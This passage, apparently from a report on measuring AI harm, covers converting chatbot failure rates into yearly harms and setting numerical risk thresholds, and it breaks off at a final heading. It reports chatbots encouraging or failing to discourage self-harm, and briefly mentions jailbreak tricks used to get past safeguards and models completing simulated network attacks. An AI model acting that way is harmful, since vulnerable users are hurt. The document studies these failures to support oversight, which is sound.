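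General stories caused a much larger error in the AI Incident Database. A language model that read the entries counted two harms in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all the increase came from two entries, one about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts and one about chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm.

Incident databases are useful for finding examples of harm and setting a minimum count, but they can't supply a rate because they contain an unknown share of the harms and no measure of use. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* calls the stage with no recorded incidents "no evidenced occurrence" and warns against treating it as evidence that no harm has occurred.

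### From a question to a class

Mengesha and colleagues try to separate use from danger by estimating both for two periods. The analyst begins with a question in a fixed form: "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?" The subject and the opportunity define the exposure, and the risk event defines the harm. If the question is too narrow, there is too little data to answer it. For example, a search for teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help would find few exact matches but many similar cases, such as those involving adults or people who survived.

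The analyst then estimates harm and exposure from the best evidence available, which falls into one of four tiers:

| Tier | Method | Example or condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the number from an authoritative source | Crash reports that companies must file |
| 2 | Combine several partial sources | Census data multiplied by a survey of how many people meet scams |
| 3 | Ask experts for a plausible range | No public figures support even a rough estimate |
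| 4 | Abstain | The experts disagree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100 |

Dividing harm by exposure gives a rate for each period. The class depends on whether the rate and the exposure each rose or fell. Confidence in the result depends on the weaker of the two estimates, harm or exposure.

| Class | Harm per use | Amount of use | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising or steady | Investigate urgently, and possibly regulate |
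| Mitigating | Falling or steady | Rising | Keep monitoring, in case the safeguards fail |
| Concentrating | Rising or steady | Falling | Protect the people who are still exposed |
| Receding | Falling | Falling or steady | Continue the current approach |
| Unclassifiable | At least one trend is too uncertain | | Collect better data |

### The case study of self-harm conversations

The main case study is the estimate of how often chatbots encourage, or fail to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in US users who seek support. No public source gives the number of such conversations or the share that go wrong, so Mengesha and colleagues combined partial sources:

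1. They took the number of weekly ChatGPT users for each month, which rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025.
2. They used ChatGPT's share of web traffic to estimate the users of all chatbots, and assumed that 18 percent live in the US. This gave 34 million weekly US users at the start and 243 million at the end.
3. They multiplied each month's users by 0.15 percent, OpenAI's figure for the weekly share of users with explicit suicidal signs, and added up the weeks.
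4. They multiplied the result by a failure rate based on OpenAI's test scores: 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with an undesired response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Failure rate | 60% | about 33% | down by almost half |

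Harm per use fell while use rose, so this case is classed as mitigating. If the failure rate had stayed at 60 percent, there would have been 7.2 million bad conversations in 2025. On these figures, the total grew because people used chatbots more, and improvements in the models prevented almost half of those 7.2 million.

With the same inputs and steady growth in users, the number of bad conversations would have peaked at about 650,000 in July 2025 and fallen to about 130,000 in December, a reversal that the yearly totals don't show. The December figure is roughly the same as in January 2024, when chatbots had a seventh as many US users. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a period. A regulator who read that harm rose by two thirds in 2025 might not realise that, on the same estimates, it was falling steeply by the end of the year.

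### How certain is the class?

To allow for errors, Mengesha and colleagues draw random values for the four totals many times and classify each draw. They assume that 95 percent of values lie within a factor of 2 of the estimate for harm and within a factor of 1.5 for exposure. They classify a draw as unclassifiable if either trend is smaller than about 5 percent. They then shift more weight to "unclassifiable" when a trend's direction varies between draws. The final weights are 58.6 percent for mitigating, 31.6 percent for unclassifiable and 9.8 percent for escalating.

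These weights are not the probabilities of each class. Under the published formulas, about 82 percent of the draws are mitigating, 14 percent escalating and 4 percent unclassifiable. Most of the 31.6 percent comes from the later adjustment, which is a reasonable but somewhat arbitrary precaution.

A more serious problem is that the computer draws harm and exposure independently, although the researchers calculated harm from exposure. If they had overestimated the number of users twofold, both totals would be double what they should be and the failure rate would be unaffected, but independent draws ignore this connection. About one in nine draws for 2024 has more bad conversations than total conversations, which is impossible. The uncertainty that matters for the rate is in the 60, 20 and 8 percent figures, and the weights don't measure it directly.

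### Did chatbots really become safer?

This finding largely follows from the failure rates that Mengesha and colleagues put into their calculation. Nobody counted bad replies in real conversations in either year. The rates come from OpenAI's hard test cases, which OpenAI says don't represent ordinary traffic, so the totals of 2.4 and 4 million are probably much too high.

OpenAI's other evidence also points to an improvement, but its size is uncertain. Clinicians who compared replies in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm found 52 percent fewer undesired replies from the October 2025 version of GPT-5 than from its predecessor, GPT-4o. In the case study, the rate falls by 87 percent, from 60 to 8 percent. If it fell by 52 percent instead, to about 29 percent, the average for 2025 would be between 43 and 49 percent, depending on whether the improvement began in August or October.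 The rate for early 2024 is a guess because there were no comparable scores for models before GPT-4o.

The case study also applies OpenAI's scores to all other chatbots, which made up about 40 percent of use by the end of 2025. If the others had not improved, the average failure rate in 2025 would have been about 44 percent, with 5.3 million bad conversations. Mengesha and colleagues are particularly concerned about companion chatbots, which tend to agree with their users and are popular with teenagers. The largest, Character.AI, grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025. An analysis of teenagers alone could give a different class.

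The estimate of exposure has a similar weakness. It assumes that the share of users who have a sensitive conversation in a given week, published in October 2025, is the same for every platform and month, so the estimated tripling of sensitive conversations reflects only a tripling of users. It also counts one conversation for each week in which a user has any, so a person who has five in a week counts once, and a conversation that lasts three weeks can count three times.

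New users might differ from earlier ones. In a survey that Mengesha and colleagues cite, the share of US adults who had used chatbots for health information doubled to 32 percent in a year. If conversations about suicide had also doubled rather than tripled, there would have been 8 million in 2025, about 2.7 million of them bad, which is hardly more than in 2024. The survey didn't ask about suicide, but this calculation shows how much the rise in the total depends on assuming that the 0.15 percent stayed constant.

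None of these alternatives changes the class, because use still rises and the failure rate still falls. Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than levels, since a constant error cancels out. If the hard tests overstated failures tenfold in both years, the true rates would be 6 and 3.3 percent, but the rate would still have fallen by almost half. This argument holds only if the error stays the same. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with its past ones, and a model could improve greatly on hard cases while changing little in ordinary conversations.

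A trend also doesn't show how large the harm is. Mengesha and colleagues stress that total harm can be large and growing even when the trend is classed as "mitigating", and that a high level of "concentrating" harm may be more urgent than a low level of "escalating" harm.

Their study of self-driving cars has a much firmer basis because they didn't derive the count of harm from the estimate of use. US law requires companies to report certain crashes, mostly involving property damage, and they reported 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The researchers estimate that the cars drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 reported crashes per million miles. The 2025 estimate depends on what share of the industry's miles Waymo, the largest operator, drives. The paper's two figures for that share, 49 and 68 percent, would give rates of 4.4 and 7.5, both below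 the 2024 rate.

The method works least well for deliberate harm, since attackers don't disclose their attempts and victims rarely report the ones that fail. For cyberattacks on large financial firms, recorded data breaches fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues suspect the fall is noise and decline to classify the trend.

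### 1,500 suicides a week is a count of overlap

Even a perfect count of bad replies wouldn't show how many injuries they caused. An estimate by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, illustrates the difficulty. In a September 2025 interview with the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025), Altman said that 15,000 people a week die by suicide and about 10 percent of the world talks to ChatGPT. He concluded that, "assuming this is right", 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT and still kill themselves. He added that they probably talked about suicide and that ChatGPT probably didn't save their lives.

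The calculation assumes that ChatGPT users die by suicide as often as everyone else. Its starting figure is also rather high. Fortune (2025) cites a World Health Organization figure of about 720,000 suicides a year, or 13,800 a week, which would reduce the result to about 1,400. Neither result depends on what ChatGPT did, so the same arithmetic would link 1,500 deaths a week to any product that a tenth of the world uses.

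Suppose that 1,500 ChatGPT users do die by suicide each week. We can't tell from that total whether ChatGPT raised or lowered its users' risk of suicide. If it raised the risk by 5 percent, it would have caused about 70 of those deaths. If it lowered the risk by 5 percent, it would have prevented about 80 others.

News reports have blurred this distinction. ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned* summarised Altman's estimate as a warning that up to 1,500 people a week may be at risk, but Altman was estimating deaths, and far more people are at risk. Researchers who reviewed news stories about chatbots and psychiatric crises say in Stuff (2026) that many stories described AI as contributing to or causing the crisis on limited evidence. Reporters did not consistently mention other explanations, such as earlier mental illness or drug use.

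Doctors' reports are more detailed but often can't establish the cause either. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose doctors considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors rather than the primary cause. A tally has to count this patient as one case or none, and either would be misleading.

### What health records and comparison groups would add

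Health records can reveal cases that never reach the news. Researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". According to Aarhus University's *New research*, they found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have made their illness worse, most often by strengthening delusions.

Dividing 38 by 54,000 gives 0.07 percent, which isn't the risk of using a chatbot because staff hadn't systematically asked patients about chatbots. Nobody knows how many patients used one or how many cases went unrecorded. The number of such notes rose over time, and the researchers think this was partly because staff had become more aware of the technology. News databases have the same reporting problem. The researchers also say the study doesn't prove a causal link, but the OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in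 Vulnerable Patients* (2026) lists news of the study as an incident in which chatbot use "directly led" to harm.

Researchers could link health records to data on chatbot use and compare hospital admissions among users and similar non-users. They could also compare each person's admissions in months of heavy use with those in their other months. This would remove the effect of stable differences between people, such as a family history of depression, but not the effect of a sudden crisis that leads someone both to the chatbot and to hospital.

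Researchers could also use linked records to estimate the chance that harm follows a bad reply. *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm* (Kelly, Franz and colleagues, 2026) finds that chatbots assess risk poorly and are slow to refer people to crisis services, and calls for follow-up studies of how such replies affect patients in the short and long term.

Comparison groups can change the conclusion. HMP Global Learning Network describes a 2026 study in which Roy Perlis and colleagues used repeated surveys of US adults to imitate a clinical trial. They found no evidence that regular AI use causes depressive symptoms. They suggest that earlier studies, which surveyed people only once, may have found a link because users and non-users already differed. But they can't rule out large effects in a very small group. If chatbots caused severe depression in 1 user in 10,000, the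 average would barely change, but 10,000 people would be affected among 100 million users.

A developer could get stronger evidence by giving a random half of its users a safer model before the rest and comparing the two halves. Because suicide is rare, a trial with a good chance of detecting a 10 percent difference would have to follow roughly 35 million people for a year, which would include about 3,000 deaths at the global suicide rate. ChatGPT has enough users for this, but hardly any academic study could recruit that many people. Researchers could use a smaller sample if they studied hospital admissions or focused on people at high risk. The trial would show how much safer one model is than the other, but not whether either is better than no chatbot.

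### Counting prevented harm

Net harm, the harm caused minus the harm prevented, depends on what AI replaces. For self-driving cars, the alternative is usually a human driver on the same road. For a chatbot, the alternative could differ between people and might be a friend, a crisis line, a web search or nobody. A chatbot that replies less well than a trained counsellor could still prevent deaths among people who would otherwise have talked to no one.

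The evidence for benefits is also weak. Altman says he hears all day about lives that ChatGPT saved, but such stories have the same flaw as stories about deaths, because nobody knows what would have happened without ChatGPT. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* cites evaluations of two mental health chatbots, Woebot and Wysa, that suggest possible benefits for depression and anxiety, but it describes the evidence as preliminary. These results may not apply to general chatbots.

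Claims that AI prevented harm should meet the same standard of proof as claims that it caused harm, and analysts should measure both by counting the same type of event over the same period. Kind replies can't be counted against deaths, because they are different types of event. A fair comparison would compare the number of suicide attempts among users with the number expected among the same people without the chatbot.

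Net harm doesn't fit easily into the classification by Mengesha and colleagues. Their formula takes the logarithm of harm, so harm must be greater than zero, but a chatbot that prevents more injuries than it causes has negative net harm. An analyst would have to report the net figure separately, for example as a difference per 100,000 user-years.

The net figure can also hide serious harm. If a chatbot caused 100 deaths and prevented 120, a trial would show only 20 fewer deaths, the same result as if it had caused 1,000 and prevented 1,020. In the second case, there would be far more room for improvement, and the chatbot might be killing mostly teenagers while saving mostly adults. Researchers would need separate results for each group and investigations of individual deaths to discover this.

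## What thresholds can be set, and in which unit?

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, which it defines by the probability and severity of harm, but it doesn't specify whether that probability is per interaction, per user or per year. The invented chatbot from earlier sections has a 1 in 10 million chance of harming someone with any one message and is practically certain to harm someone over a year, and either probability fits the Act's definition.

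The choice matters because a company's duties depend on its system's class. The Act bans systems with unacceptable risk, imposes requirements on high-risk ones and leaves most others unregulated. A company whose system falls in an area the Act lists as critical can still avoid the high-risk class if it judges that the system poses no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies pick whichever interpretation suits them. For example, a company could equate probability with the harms it has observed so far, collect very little data, observe no harm and report a risk of zero. The European Commission has not prescribed a calculation method that would prevent this.

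Gasiola and colleagues ask for estimates under several interpretations of the event rather than picking one as correct. They also propose that regulators look at severity first and consider probability only for harms that are severe enough. They argue that the Act already works this way, since it bans police from using real-time biometric identification in public spaces, with some exceptions, however unlikely a given passer-by is to be harmed. Regulators would then weigh the expected harm against the benefits of the system's purpose, and how much regulation would reduce the harm against what regulation would cost. This would explain why the Act bans emotion recognition at work but allows it for medical or safety reasons.

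This approach helps a regulator decide which systems to examine, but it doesn't set a numerical threshold. Two regulators could agree that a harm is severe and still disagree about whether 1 in 10 million is a low probability. Assessing severity first could also miss harms that build up. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of social media posts that each affect a user's mental health slightly. A regulator who judged the severity of one post would drop the case before considering the total effect over a year, so the severity test has to apply to the accumulated effect on a person.

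### Limits per message, per person and in total

A regulator could limit the risk per interaction, the risk to one person over a year, or the total number of harms in a year. The next table applies one limit of each kind to the invented chatbot and its smaller rival, which is twice as dangerous per message but has a hundredth as many users.

| Unit | Limit | Invented chatbot | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
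| One message | 1 in 7 million | 1 in 10 million: passes | 1 in 5 million: fails |
| One user for one year | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 2,000: passes | 1 in 1,000: fails |
| All users for one year | 10,000 harms | 50,000: fails | 1,000: passes |

A limit per message is the easiest for developers to work with, because they can test replies before release without predicting how much people will use the product. But it doesn't account for the amount of use. If the invented chatbot's users sent 10,000 messages a year instead of 5,000, their yearly risk would double to 1 in 1,000 and exceed the limit per person, even though the risk per message would stay within its limit.

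A limit per person protects each user regardless of how popular the product is. But the regulator has to specify which person the limit applies to, because a limit on the average user's risk permits far higher risks for a few users.

A limit on the total controls the burden on hospitals and families, but it also restricts growth, because a company at its limit that doubles its number of users has to halve the risk to each of them. This may be reasonable for a very large company. The limit is easy to evade, however, if it applies to each company separately. Five companies with 10,000 harms each would all comply, and together they would cause as much harm as the invented chatbot.

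### Limits in other industries

The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, limits an individual's yearly risk of death. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), it treats a risk above 1 in 1,000 a year as unacceptable for workers, and a risk above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable for members of the public exposed to it by someone else. It regards risks below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, employers must reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

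HSE has a separate limit for large accidents. It considers an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if it is estimated to happen more than once in 5,000 years. A plant can meet the limits for individuals and still exceed this one. Suppose that a plant has 1,000 neighbours and that an explosion, expected once in 2,000 years, would kill 50 of them. Each neighbour's yearly risk of being killed is 1 in 40,000, well within the limit for the public, but the explosion is expected more often than once in 5,000 years.

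*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two further examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

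Each of these numbers applies only to the unit it was set for. Even with a limit of 1 in a billion per message, the invented chatbot could harm 500 people a year and still comply.

Aviation regulators derived a limit for each possible system failure from an overall accident rate. According to AMC 25.1309, the European guidance, they started from about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of those accidents to aircraft systems. They then divided that rate, 1 in 10 million per flight hour, among roughly 100 possible failures, which gave 1 in a billion per flight hour for each. Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose a similar division for AI in *CENTRY*, a method for monitoring deployed systems. They define risk as the expected harm over a stated period and divide a "risk budget" among a system's datasets, hardware and models.

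The division is more convincing for aircraft, because engineers can list the ways a plane's controls may fail. Nobody has a comparable list for a chatbot that people use for everything from recipes to marital crises. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that their three components aren't causally independent, and that behaviour alone may not show how much each contributes.

The best argument for applying HSE's yearly limits to AI is that a death is equally bad whether a factory or a chatbot causes it. The main counterargument is Starr's distinction between chosen and imposed risk, since most users choose a chatbot and benefit from it, while a factory's neighbours do neither. HSE's limits partly reflect this distinction, since the limit for workers is ten times as high as the one for the public. On that reasoning, a regulator could set a looser limit for adult users than for non-users whom a user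 might hurt. Children would presumably need the stricter limit too. HSE's individual limits cover only deaths, so regulators would need other limits for psychological harm.

### Do AI developers set numerical limits?

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, 16 AI developers promised to state the point at which a severe risk from their models would become intolerable. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 of the resulting safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether a developer states the most risk it will accept as a probability and severity of harm. Every developer scored below 25 percent on this criterion. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition.

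*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of thresholds from the three best-known developers, using versions published up to April 2026. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which is close to a numerical limit but has no number. OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training. In April 2026, Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether a model passes this threshold.

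*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) likewise criticizes phrases such as "meaningful uplift" as too vague to enforce consistently, though they identify a real concern. The vagueness also makes it hard for outsiders to notice when a company relaxes its standards. If a company lowers its safeguards but keeps the word "severe", nobody can show that it now accepts more risk.

The law doesn't fill this gap. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires them to write a framework and justify why the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers define their own tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and the Code sets no maximum probability of harm. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, but it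 gives no frequency. HSE's criterion for large accidents uses almost the same number of deaths and sets a frequency of once in 5,000 years. SB 53 lets the state fine a developer for breaking its own framework, so a limit on harm can be enforced this way only if the framework contains one.

Developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. These are practical because a developer can test what a model can do without knowing how many criminals will try to use it. Ziosi and colleagues object that ability is only a stand-in for risk. The same model is more dangerous if anyone can download it than if only a few vetted customers can use it, but a capability test gives the same result in both cases.

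Many developers also judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to a baseline such as their own previous model, a competitor's model or a world without AI. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a moving baseline can hide a steady rise in total risk. If every developer accepts a model that is 10 percent riskier than a competitor's latest, the risk doubles after about eight rounds. A fixed limit on risk per user-year would prevent this.

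A numerical threshold is of little use without a unit. In an example from *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), an organisation approves a system because its risk score is 0.18 and the threshold is 0.25. The example doesn't specify whether 0.18 is a probability, an expected loss or a position on a scale, so a reader can't tell how much harm the organisation has accepted.

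### Yearly damage as a common unit for misuse

Anterola and colleagues try to make the developers' thresholds for cyberattacks comparable by translating them into expected damage per year. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the probability of success and the damage from a success. They do this once with AI and once without it, take the difference, and add up the differences:

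added harm per year = Σ (attempts × success probability × damage, with AI − the same product without AI)

Suppose criminals attempt some kind of fraud 10,000 times a year, 1 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The baseline loss, without AI, is $100 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 12,000 and the success rate to 2 percent, losses rise to $240 million, so AI has added $140 million. This calculation resembles the one in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, except that here AI can also increase the number of attempts.

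Anterola and colleagues then multiply the harm with AI by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for access through a public API, lower for vetted access, and can be higher for models that anyone can download.

By this method, public access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add about $68 billion in damage a year. The researchers compare this with the $1 billion in SB 53. To stay below $1 billion, a developer would have to use measures such as identity checks and monitoring to cut effective exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access.

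The $68 billion figure is very rough. It scales with an estimate of $500 billion for the yearly cost of cybercrime, which could be as low as $100 billion or as high as $1 trillion. The researchers chose the other inputs themselves and describe them as illustrative. They also left out how AI helps defenders, although about $50 billion of the total comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware, where they think defensive AI is most mature. Their conclusion that public access exceeds $1 billion is still much more secure than their conclusion about vetted access. Even if defenders cancelled out all of that $50 billion and cybercrime cost only $100 billion a year, the result for public access would be almost $4 billion.

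More basically, the $68 billion and the $1 billion are in different units. SB 53's $1 billion applies to a single incident, while the $68 billion is the estimated total for a year of attacks. Sixty-eight million frauds of $1,000 each would produce the same yearly total without any incident of the kind the law describes. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and use the $1 billion only as a point of reference. To test a model against the law's definition, an analyst would need the yearly probability of an incident that costs more than $1 billion, which the yearly total doesn't provide.

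The threshold they propose doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network at least some of the time. No model did so before 2026. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 runs, and in the latest figures Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as "High" and introduced safeguards under its framework. Anthropic had never settled on a threshold for cyberattacks and had dropped the category from its framework in February, so Mythos Preview's result didn't trigger any safeguards under that framework.

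Even this threshold depends on the amount of testing. The rule applies when the lower end of the confidence interval for the completion rate is above zero, which happens after one success. A model that completes the attack 1 percent of the time would have about a 10 percent chance of triggering the rule in 10 runs and a 63 percent chance in 100. Models also do better when they can generate more text during a run. Anterola and colleagues therefore want the number of runs and the computing budget fixed in advance.

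They set up the same kind of calculation for biological weapons, with casualties in place of dollars, but give no result because they consider the evidence too limited. A successful attack requires several stages, such as obtaining a pathogen and spreading it, and most tests of AI models cover only the stages that depend on information. A limit on expected deaths per year would depend largely on guesses about the other stages.

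### From a benchmark score to a yearly cost

Yu and colleagues start from a failure rate on a benchmark and estimate what it might cost a platform in a year. Their example concerns copyright, where the harm is a payment and not an injury:

1. GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, failed on 0.6 percent of a benchmark's copyright requests that used known tricks for getting past safeguards.
2. About 1 percent of real conversations in WildChat contained such tricks.
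3. About 0.2 percent of alleged infringements lead to a lawsuit, judging by the number of US copyright cases and takedown notices.
4. A medium-sized platform with 1,000 daily users and ten queries per user receives 3.65 million queries a year.
5. A typical award of damages is about $31,600.

On these figures, the platform has about 220 failures a year and a lawsuit roughly every two years. The expected cost is about $14,000 a year, which Yu and colleagues round to $10,000. That is $14 per user whatever the platform's size, so the total would be $14 million with a million daily users. A company can also start with the cost it will accept and calculate the highest failure rate that keeps within it. If it will accept only $1,000 a year for the medium-sized platform, the model may fail on no more than about 0.04 percent of such requests.

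Yu and colleagues present this as an illustration, and two of the inputs are weak. The 1 percent includes tricks used for any purpose, because nobody knows what share of them concerned copyright. The $31,600 is an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives little weight to the largest awards. An expected cost requires the ordinary average, which is about 13 times as high if the awards follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale. The expected cost would then be closer to $180,000 a year, and an insurer who charged $14,000 would lose money.

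The same paper shows why one pass mark shouldn't apply to every topic. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 15.2 percent of the benchmark's sexual requests, about seven times its failure rate for self-harm. Sexual requests were also far more common in WildChat, so the calculation used earlier for self-harm gives about 1 failure in 110 queries for sexual content, compared with 1 in 90,000 for self-harm. (The paper's table has a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't match its formula.) A rule that models must refuse 95 percent of requests in each category would therefore permit very different numbers of failures in use from one category to another, even before accounting for how serious each failure is.

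### A worked example of a limit

Suppose that a regulator allows a chatbot to cause at most 1 harm per million user-years, a figure borrowed from HSE's boundary for broadly acceptable risk, and that the average user sends 5,000 messages a year. The limit is then 2 harms per 10 billion messages. Nobody can test this directly. To show that the chatbot met the limit, a developer would need 15 billion messages without harm, by the rule of three, and would have to find out what happened to the people who sent them.

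The developer can instead derive a limit on undesired responses from the three factors used earlier. Assume that 0.05 percent of messages are sensitive, that 1 undesired response in 1,000 leads to harm, and that no harm arises from other messages. The average user then has 2.5 sensitive messages a year:

allowed rate = 1 in a million ÷ (2.5 × 1 in 1,000) = 1 in 2,500

The chatbot may give at most 1 undesired response per 2,500 sensitive messages. A developer can show with 95 percent confidence that it meets this limit by running about 7,500 independent trials without a failure. The invented chatbot, which answers 1 in 50 sensitive messages badly, would have a failure rate 50 times the limit.

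A chatbot that only just meets the limit would have a 5 percent chance of passing this test by getting through 7,500 trials without a failure. One twice as good as required would have a 22 percent chance, and one ten times as good would have a 74 percent chance. Developers with good but imperfect models would do better to run more trials and allow a few failures.

A limit on the average user's risk offers little protection to the people most at risk. Someone who sends 500 sensitive messages a year would face an annual risk of 1 in 5,000, which is 200 times the limit. The total harm could also be large. If 1.2 billion people used the chatbot and their average risk was at the limit, the chatbot would cause 1,200 harms a year. The next table shows how much stricter the requirement becomes if the regulator protects the heavy user or caps the total.

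| What the regulator limits | Undesired responses allowed | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Average user: 1 in a million a year | 1 in 2,500 sensitive messages | 7,500 |
| All 1.2 billion users: 100 harms a year | 1 in 30,000 | 90,000 |
| User with 500 sensitive messages: 1 in a million a year | 1 in 500,000 | 1.5 million |

The least certain input is the chance that an undesired response leads to harm. If it were 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, the limit for the average user would fall to 1 in 25,000 and the developer would need 75,000 clean trials. Yu and colleagues recommend that developers add a safety margin, as engineers do when they design a bridge to carry several times its expected load. A tenfold margin would also raise the number of trials to 75,000. It would help account for test messages being easier than real ones, although nobody knows whether ten is enough.

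### Do probabilistic limits suit AI?

Roel Dobbe, a system safety researcher, argues that thresholds based on failure rates may not suit AI systems. Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment for systems whose parts, such as valves and pumps, break at random. According to Yu and colleagues' summary of his argument, AI systems fail through complicated interactions between the technology, its users and the institutions around them. A chatbot could stay within its limit on undesired responses and still isolate a user through months of acceptable replies, so an accurate failure rate would give false assurance.

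Yu and colleagues reply that the same is true of nuclear plants and aircraft, which also depend on the people and organisations that run them. Engineers in those industries know their estimates are incomplete. They use the estimates to compare orders of magnitude and find the largest sources of risk, then add safety margins and other analysis. This is a good answer to the claim that complexity rules out probabilities altogether. But those industries have decades of accident records and designs that stay the same for years, while a chatbot's developer may replace its model several times a year.

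The quality of the evidence also differs between harms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence as robust for some risks, including harms from AI-generated media. For others, especially those from future capabilities, it consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Numerical limits are much easier to defend where the evidence is robust. The yearly probability of an AI-assisted pandemic would be so uncertain that a company could argue for almost any value, so a threshold based on what the model can do is probably more useful. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) likewise recommends combining capability tests with analysis of threats and impacts, because no method is perfect.

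Some legal scholars object that numbers can't express violations of fundamental rights. The European Commission took a similar view about pricing them when it proposed the AI Act. Gasiola and colleagues answer that courts already rank such violations and sometimes price them. For instance, an EU court awarded one person €400 because the Commission had unlawfully transferred their data abroad. A regulator can also limit the number of violations without pricing them, for example by capping how many people a year a system may wrongly refuse a loan because of their ethnicity.

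Limits could also encourage companies to avoid looking for harm, like the company that collects little data and reports a risk of zero. A regulator can reverse this incentive by comparing the limit with the upper end of the confidence interval instead of the observed rate. A company with 100 trials and no failures could then claim only that its failure rate is below 3 percent, and it would have to test more to claim a lower rate.

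A limit can also look like permission to harm people up to that number. HSE avoids this in the range between its two boundaries, where employers who meet the limit must still reduce risk. If a regulator applied the same duty to the chatbot with 1,200 harms a year, the developer would have to install a cheap filter that would prevent 300 of them.

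## What should an evaluation report state?

Readers respond differently to the same risk when its unit changes. Most of the evidence comes from research on driving, disease and insurance, but coverage of OpenAI's figures suggests that this also applies to AI risks.

### Risk per trip and risk over a lifetime

In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein tried to explain why few American motorists wore seat belts. They estimated that 1 car trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and 1 in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Someone who thinks about one trip at a time has little reason to wear a seat belt. But the average American made about 800 car trips a year, or 40,000 in 50 years. Over that many trips, the formula that converts risk per interaction into risk per user-year gives a 1 percent chance of a fatal accident and a 33 percent chance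 of at least one disabling injury.

The researchers showed these figures to 79 people, mostly students, who had answered an advertisement in the University of Oregon's newspaper. One randomly chosen group saw the risk per trip, and the other saw the risk over 40,000 trips. In the first group, 4 of the 41 people (10 percent) thought the information would change how often they wore a seat belt. In the second group, 39 percent expected to wear one more often. A law requiring belts or air bags was supported by 54 percent of the first group and 78 percent of the second.

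The groups were also given different statements about seat belts. The figures per trip came with a statement that seat belts were "just not necessary", and the lifetime figures with a statement that wearing them was "quite important". These statements may have caused some or all of the effect. The participants also reported only what they expected to do, and Slovic and colleagues had no assurance that the new attitudes would last or change anyone's behaviour.

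An earlier experiment by the same group suggests why a tiny risk per trip has so little effect. Players of a farm management game could insure against five hazards, all with the same expected loss. Only 33 percent insured against a 1 in 500 chance of losing $247,500 and with it the farm, but 73 percent insured against a 1 in 4 chance of losing $1,980. People seem to ignore hazards whose probability is close to zero, however bad the outcome. A risk of 1 in 10 million per message is far smaller than any in the game.

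A report that gives a lifetime risk should show how it was calculated. *Determining Risks with Statistics—and with Humanity*, a 1985 article on later seat-belt messages by Slovic and Norman Schwalm, puts the risk of death at about 1 in 4 million per trip and the number of trips in a lifetime at about 50,000. Multiplying them gives 1 in 80, but the article says about 1 person in 140 dies in a car accident. The two figures probably come from different data, and a reader can't reconcile them without knowing how each was calculated.

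### Days, years, percentages and counts

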